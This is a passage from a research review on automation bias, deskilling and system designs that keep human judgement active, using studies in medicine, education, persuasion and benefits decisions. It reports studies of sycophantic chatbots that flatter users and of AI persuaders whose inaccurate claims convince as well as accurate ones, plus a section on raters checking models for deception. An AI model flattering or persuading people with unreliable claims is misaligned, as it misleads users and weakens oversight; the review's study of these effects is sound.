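| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
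|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: abandoned own answer | 15 of 23 | 2 of 25 |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources, because CORA was right far more often when the sources supported its answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians lost most of their resistance to that answer. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to see support for CORA's. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

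The balance was worse in a pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 estimates made with AI, the experts moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it was associated with larger errors when they happened.

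Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 reversals as strong automation bias. They use an example to answer the possible objection that the experts were unsure and sensibly trusted the AI. A loan officer hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, but defers to software that rates him a high risk. The applicant has an irregular income, and the officer knows that the software's training data included few such people. The officer's low confidence does not excuse his deferring, because he had a specific reason to distrust the software in this case.

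That is persuasive about the loan officer, but a reversal alone does not show that anyone made his mistake. If software is right in 80 of 100 disagreements with a doctor and she is right in the other 20, she can defer every time, abandon 20 right answers, and still serve her patients well. Evidence of misplaced trust must come from the balance of good and bad reversals, or from what people knew about the machine's weaknesses. The physicians who used CORA gained on balance, while the pathologists lost.

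A third medical study shows how much depends on the machine's error rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists did harm by adopting its error in 12 of those. An AI that is wrong in about one observation in 44 gives people few errors to adopt, but it also gives them little reason to stay alert. A short trial cannot show how they would behave after years of using it.

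Training may not solve the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of physicians who had taken a course on using AI and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice when diagnosing written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those who saw only sound advice scored about 85 per cent, while those who saw deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent. The trial had only 44 participants and no untrained group, so it shows that the course did not make physicians immune to bad advice, but not whether the course helped.

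Another experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe suggests that a label alone can change people's behaviour. Participants in a game had to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

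Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias also undermines people's autonomy. For example, a radiologist acts against her own belief if she thinks a lung nodule is probably dangerous but discharges the patient because the software calls it benign. They accept that this argument fails if she sincerely considers the software a better judge than herself. They also argue that workplaces can teach people to stop seeing themselves as legitimate decision-makers, for instance by demanding a long justification whenever someone disagrees with the software.

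Some people defer to machines they don't fully trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk. Teaching them about automation bias would not help much, since they already know that the tools may be wrong.

### Losing a skill

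The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients during the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients during the three months afterwards.

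The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned the skill. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

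Even if AI caused the whole decline, patients overall might still benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 32 per cent of patients when the AI is on and 22.4 per cent when it is off. A hospital would then find adenomas in more patients than before if it used AI in more than about 63 per cent of procedures. Patients examined without the AI at a hospital that has it would be worse off.

Randomised trials give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints improved practice scores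 even more and largely avoided the worse exam results.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 per cent. Some who used AI to ask about concepts still scored well, though people who ask such questions may be better learners anyway.

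These trials measured what people failed to learn over a few hours or weeks. They do not show that someone who already has a skill will lose it. But if the effect holds in ordinary training, a hospital that keeps all its skilled doctors until they retire could still lack skilled replacements.

### Practical wisdom without practice

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman extend the worry to judgement in *AI and Phronesis* (2022). They follow Aristotle in holding that people acquire practical wisdom by making practical decisions. A judge who follows sentencing guidelines makes fewer of these decisions, as does a manager whose software ranks applicants. They argue that losing enough of these decisions could weaken people's judgement in general, even if the software were fairer than they are. They also think that people value the ability to judge for its own sake, so better results might not make up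 for losing it.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, had made a related argument in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She borrowed the idea of deskilling from studies of how machinery displaced craft workers' skills, and argued that moral skills also need regular practice, which technology can take away. A family that leaves an ageing parent's care to a robot may lose chances to learn patience and to notice what another person needs. But Vallor did not think this was inevitable, because a robot that did the heavy physical work might leave an exhausted daughter with more patience for her father.

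The studies of skill support only part of this argument. They suggest that people who hand over a task may become worse at it or fail to learn it. They do not test whether handing over one kind of decision makes people worse at other kinds, and we would not expect an endoscopist who misses more adenomas to become a worse friend. Eisikovits and Feldman need evidence of that wider effect to support their claim about judgement in general.

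Moral skill may also develop differently from a skill like algebra. A student can check her answers, but a manager may never find out whether she hired the best candidate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop skilled intuition only where their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they have enough opportunity to learn. Many of the clinicians in Meehl's comparisons had years of practice and still predicted no better than a formula. If judges learn little from sentencing because they seldom find out what happens to the people they sentence, they have less skill to lose than Eisikovits and Feldman fear.

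Hills's account of moral understanding suggests a better test. Researchers could randomly assign trainee managers to handle difficult personnel cases with or without a model's advice for a year, then take the advice away. They would ask the trainees to explain their decisions in new cases and say how those decisions would change if a detail were different. Trainees who had learned only to repeat the model's advice should do badly on the altered cases. Those who had challenged the advice might do better than those who had worked without it.

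### Advice and persuasion

More direct evidence shows that machines can change what people think is right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a language model. Those given a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those given a model that did not flatter them. The researchers measured what people intended to do, so the effect on their actual relationships is unclear.

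In an earlier study, *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, and participants tended to follow whichever advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it, and people who do not notice that they have deferred cannot easily decide to stop. The dilemmas were artificial, however, and a view formed in a few minutes may not last.

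Research on persuasion suggests that people get little protection from this by accepting a machine's view only after its arguments have convinced them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change participants' minds about British policy questions in typed conversations. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

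The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and message length to human levels, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

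Being convinced by such a system is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Evidence for a conclusion is strong only if it would be much less likely to appear if the conclusion were false. Suppose a model could persuade 48 per cent of opponents when its conclusion was true and 44 per cent when it was false. Someone who began with no idea whether the conclusion was true, and was then persuaded, should be only about 52 per cent confident in it. The 44 per cent is invented, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare true conclusions with false ones, but their results on individual claims make a small gap plausible.

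The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people, whereas an AI adviser need not try to. The effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later. One conversation is unlikely to transform someone's moral outlook, but the experiment cannot show what years of daily advice would do. The result still casts doubt on Tsai and Ku's proposal, because a person who compares her reasons with a machine's may find the machine's more convincing whether or not they are better.

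### Skills worth losing

People have always deferred to others, and they have often been glad to lose skills they no longer needed. Lange points out that patients trust doctors and clients trust lawyers without following most of their reasoning. Few people who use a calculator miss long division. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king may have been right, but hardly anyone would give up writing for a better memory.

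Losing a skill does little harm if the machine is reliable, someone else can step in when it fails, and people did not value the skill for itself. Long division meets all these conditions. Flying an aircraft by hand does not meet the second condition, because only the pilots on board can take over, as the crash of Air France Flight 447 showed. Reading X-rays may come to meet all three, but only if hospitals can detect the software's errors without relying on the skill their radiologists have lost.

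Moral judgement is harder to give up, since a person needs some of it to choose an adviser. Someone who had none could not tell good advice from flattery, and asking a second machine would not help, because she could not judge its advice either. This is a reason to keep enough judgement to recognise bad advice, but Eisikovits and Feldman want people to keep more than that. If people also value judging for its own sake, they can do it in their own lives, where they suffer more of the harm from their mistakes. A patient with a sound case for a knee operation should not have to accept a worse decision so that a clinician can keep practising moral judgement.

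Deferring to machines can also make a whole society lose a skill, which is more harmful than one person losing it. A doctor who can no longer read an X-ray unaided does little harm while her colleagues still can. Lange tells users to reconsider when a comparably reliable authority disagrees with the machine, but if every doctor has learned from the same software, none of them is likely to disagree. On the pre-emption view, people should follow whoever has the better record, but this also depends on some people keeping the skill, because establishing that record requires someone who can judge the cases independently.

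## Designing systems that keep human judgement at work

If some people need to keep the ability to judge cases without a machine, the design of the systems they use every day matters. In a 1992 simulator study, an automated checklist gave pilots wrong advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that 75 per cent of these pilots did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist. Both groups faced the same emergency, so much of the difference presumably came from how they received the advice. Researchers have since proposed many designs meant to keep people thinking, but they have hardly tested some of them.

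### Answering before the machine does

In one simple design, the person gives their own answer before seeing the machine's. This is a type of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Doctors, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. Answering first keeps the person's opinion independent of the machine's, and they need that independence to correct the machine's mistakes.

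In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it.

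| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have lost about as many correct answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing is therefore worthwhile only where following a machine's mistake does more harm than rejecting its good advice.

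On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose software by surveying its staff might therefore pick the version that protects patients least.

Later results are mixed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants and showed them a supposed AI's view either before or after they answered. Wrong advice affected their judgements, particularly when it came first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that experts in the pathology experiment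 gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent estimate. Answering first therefore records a person's initial judgement but does not stop them from abandoning it. It may also make them cling to a mistake, as clinicians often did in the seven medical studies that compared first and final answers.

Some of this research may exaggerate how readily professionals follow machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. But experts can still show this bias, as the dermatology physicians who abandoned right answers did.

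The main cost is time. A reviewer who must decide every case before seeing the software's answer saves little work by having the software.

### Questions and counter-evidence

A reflection machine prompts users with questions about a recommendation before they act on it. Pim Haselager and colleagues have developed the idea for medical software. A doctor might be prompted to consider why the software made the recommendation, what else could explain the findings, or which facts about the patient the software overlooked. Medicare's reviewer might see the question "The file says that she declined physiotherapy. Do you know why?" The aim is to protect the reviewer's ability to notice what the file leaves out and to make the decision her own.

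Defeaters give the user a reason to doubt the recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the system's reliability, for example by warning that a patient is unlike anyone in its training data. A rebutting defeater supplies evidence for a different answer, such as laboratory results that fit another disease. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, give the example of NarxCare, an American system that checks people's medicine purchases for signs of opioid addiction. Those purchases can include painkillers for a sick pet. A warning that a vet had written the prescription would give the doctor a reason to question a high score.

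Jovchevski and colleagues recommend both tools but accept that people could learn to click through the questions. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user has written. They also concede that too many warnings would overload people, and that neither tool suits decisions that someone must make within seconds.

Another objection is that the reflection machine may fail to raise the important issue. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that users are less likely to defer to it because it gives them questions rather than facts. This is only partly convincing, since questions direct attention. If the questions cover the surgeon's billing but not the distance to a clinic, a reviewer may spend her effort on the wrong problem. Defeaters carry a similar risk. Pilots sometimes miss a fault because no alarm has sounded, and a reviewer may take the absence of a warning to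 mean that a file is safe to sign.

The case for these tools rests mostly on argument, and Buijsman and colleagues say that evidence on defeaters is still lacking. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the closest test, three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how far people took on an AI's bias. This matters because, in Vicente and Matute's earlier work, people who had used a biased AI to classify medical images went on making its errors without it. But telling people that an AI can be wrong is different from telling them that it may be wrong about this patient, which requires software that can flag its own likely mistakes.

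### Finding out who was right

People could also learn when to trust a machine by seeing how its past recommendations turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most experiments give them no chance to do so. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review that found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with such feedback.

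| Design | Together, compared with the better of the two alone (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows suggest why explanations have had disappointing results. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but someone who sees how cases turn out may learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

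No study in the reanalysis varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The result for explanations with feedback rests on 24 measurements, and its interval includes zero. Still, Berger and colleagues found some support in three studies that recorded every answer. Participants moved towards a more accurate AI over time when they had informative signals to learn from, but not when they had none.

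Outside the laboratory, somebody has to find out the right answers. A benefits agency could ask a second panel to decide a random 50 of every 1,000 claims from scratch. At 45 minutes each, that would take one person nearly 38 hours. If the software is wrong in one claim in ten, the sample would contain about five of its mistakes, so a referee might need many months to learn what they have in common. The agency could speed this up by also telling her the outcome of every appeal, although people who appeal are not typical claimants.

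### Helping people who check AI

AI companies pay people to judge their models' answers, partly to detect unsafe behaviour. These raters now need help because the answers are getting longer and harder to check. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive.

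In one arrangement, a version of Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. Three raters answered each question, and their most common answer became the final one.

| Right answers | Raters alone | With a list of answers | With the task in parts |
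|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans by AI agents | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Both kinds of help made raters worse at catching the model's mistakes, which is what they are there to do, although dividing the task looks mildly useful when judged by overall accuracy. Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong. Raters working alone corrected about 500 of these, whereas those with the list corrected about 280. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 16 per cent on another.

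Dividing the work looked promising in the newer of the two reviews of human and AI teams, but in this study the work was mostly divided in name only. On one set of questions about different cultures, the software had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left nothing blank. The raters were again reviewing a finished answer, now in smaller pieces. A fairer test would leave the important parts blank for the raters to fill in.

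The comparisons are also observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the gap. Each kind of help used a different model, so it is impossible to tell whether the method or the model was responsible. Spending more time on a question did not reliably make raters more accurate.

Shi and colleagues think it may be better to show raters evidence without a verdict. They cite a 2026 study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's conclusion. For a knee operation, the software could retrieve the surgeon's notes and the distance to the nearest physiotherapist, and leave out its recommendation. The reviewer would save the time she now spends searching but would still have to decide.

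### Giving people work of their own

Buijsman and colleagues are concerned with domain-specific autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own actions within a field such as medicine or finance. It requires competence at the work and values that are really her own. They think competence suffers most when someone's main job is to correct a machine, because she gets little practice and the machine's failures are too rare to hold her attention. They cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23 per cent worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports.

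One recommendation is to give the person and the machine separate tasks. A car could nudge the steering wheel and vary the pressure in the pedal while the driver keeps driving. Drivers with this help did not react more slowly, whereas drivers of self-driving cars reacted more slowly the more they trusted the car. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI, instead of the usual two radiologists, read each scan independently, and either could flag it. This arrangement detected more cancers with less work, and the radiologist still read scans as before.

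This rule suits screening, where a false alarm usually leads only to further tests. If Medicare applied it to knee operations, it would approve any request that either a clinician or the software approved. If clinicians wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 sound requests, the software wrongly refuses 40, and their errors are independent, both would wrongly refuse only two or three of the same requests. But their errors are probably not independent, and Medicare would also pay for every needless operation that either approved. The clinician would have to decide every case, so the software would not save her any time.

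Where people and machines must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the machine, like the training that pilots have to repeat. They know of no evidence on whether such training would help people notice an AI's failures.

Buijsman and colleagues' proposals about values are also untested. In one experiment they describe, people wrote about social media with the help of a model biased for or against it, and their opinions afterwards tended to shift towards the model's. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues want systems to slow people down so that they reflect on such changes, and to adapt to each user's values so that there is less influence to resist. These aims conflict to some extent, because a system that adapts to its user gives her less to reflect on. Adapting to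 an official's personal values would also be a mistake if the people she decides about are entitled to equal treatment.

### Systems that may not refuse

A system with one-way authority may advance a person's case but may not refuse it. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies this rule to humanitarian aid. Its system ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". People set the weights it gives to different criteria and can veto its choices. Similarly, in Medicare's trial, software may approve an operation but only a clinician may refuse one. Learning to defer hands people the cases they are more likely than the system to get right, and Chang's Parity Framework hands them hard choices. One-way authority instead hands them every possible refusal, so that a person answers for it.

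Nowak tested his model on 5.6 million sessions with simulated people whose moral preferences he had fixed in advance. It passed all sixteen of his checks, which shows that it can recover preferences from choices when the preferences have roughly the structure he assumed. Nobody has yet trained it on real people's choices, and there is no evidence about how officials would use the queue.

A ranked queue can also leave people without help even though nobody decided to refuse them. Suppose an agency can help 1,000 households and the software ranks 3,000. Officials work down the list and run out of money after reading 1,500 files. The software only ranked the households, but the last 1,500 receive nothing and no official has considered their cases. The agency could reduce this problem by having officials read a random sample from the bottom of the list, which would at least show whether the ranking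 was leaving out households in desperate need.

An experiment with emergency calls suggests that a system that only flags cases may influence people less than one that recommends an action. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports that a biased AI strongly influenced participants when it recommended an action, such as calling the police. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. A queue position also ranks the case, though, so an official may treat number 2,900 as weak before opening the file.

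### Assistants that ask

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial adviser would work out what a user's principles imply and tell her. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an alternative in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). Like Socrates, their assistant would question her. It would ask what she means by a word like "fair", check the facts she relies on and point out where her reasons conflict, but leave the conclusion to her.

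Suppose a manager is deciding whether to dismiss a man who is often late because he looks after his mother. The assistant might ask the manager whether she would dismiss someone who was late because of a long commute, and what she would say to the colleagues who cover for him. Answering these questions gives her practice in the abilities that Hills counts as moral understanding.

Lara and Deckers made a philosophical proposal but did not test it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that Socratic agents built on language models can engage people and prompt them to reflect, but someone can reflect at length and still decide badly. The best comparison may be with the Turkish students whose AI gave hints instead of answers. They largely avoided the harm to their exam results, but what worked in mathematics may not work for moral questions.

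An assistant can also steer people through its questions. "Has he let you down before?" and "Who looks after his mother when he is at work?" may both be fair questions, but they push the manager towards different decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues add that, over months of use, a person and a model may adapt to each other until the questions only confirm what she already thinks. A designer could guard against this by having the assistant argue for whichever option the manager rejects, though she might soon tire of it.

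### A signature or a judgement

We can use Nevada's plan for unemployment claims to compare these ideas with an ordinary signature. Suppose the software would refuse 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly.

In the signature design, the referee sees the recommendation, glances at the file and signs, which takes five minutes. In the judgement design, she first sees the evidence on each disputed point without the recommendation, and can open the full transcript. She records a decision and a short reason. Then she sees the software's recommendation and any evidence against her decision, and makes the final ruling. If this takes 45 minutes, it is a quarter of the three hours that rulings took before.

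Nobody has tested these designs against each other, so the error rates here are assumptions. Suppose that a referee who only signs corrects 10 of the 100 wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 5 sound ones. When she judges for herself, she corrects 50 but mistakenly overturns 60. In a third design, she judges for herself only when a warning appears, and otherwise just signs. Suppose that warnings appear on 250 claims, including 70 of the wrong refusals.

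| | Signature | Judgement | Judgement after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee's time | 83 hours | 750 hours | 250 hours |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 90 | 50 | 62 |
| Sound refusals overturned | 5 | 60 | 16 |
| Total errors | 95 | 110 | 78 |

On these figures, asking for a judgement every time produces more errors than asking for a signature. It could still be the better design, because it wrongly refuses 40 fewer people. Leaving time aside, it does less harm if a wrong refusal is at least 1.4 times as bad as a wrong approval, which is plausible when the claimant has no other income. But it takes an extra 667 hours, or about 19 weeks of one referee's work, and claimants have to wait while she does it.

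The third version makes the fewest errors, but only because its warnings are good. If the warnings appeared at random, this version would make about 99 errors, slightly more than just signing, and take three times as long. An agency should measure how many wrong refusals its warnings catch before relying on them to decide which claims get a proper hearing.

The two designs differ most in what the referee can say to someone she has refused. If she only signed the software's decision, she can say only that the software is usually right, which Jovchevski and colleagues think is not enough when someone's fundamental interests are at stake. A referee who judged the case herself can say that she believed the employer because the shift records supported his account, and the claimant can then dispute the records. In the third version, 750 people would receive only a signature, so the agency would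 need to let any of them ask for a hearing.

Asking for a judgement also lets the agency compare the referee's first answer with her final one and see how often she changed her mind for the worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias, so it matters how the agency uses this record. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made fewer errors of this kind when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for a different part of the task. An agency that assessed referees by rulings per hour could therefore undo much of the benefit.

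Nevada's plan has a similar flaw, since only disagreeing with the software leads to extra work and an investigation. Asking referees for a short written reason whether or not they agree would reduce that difference. The agency could also investigate a random sample of agreements, so that referees can't be sure of avoiding scrutiny by agreeing.
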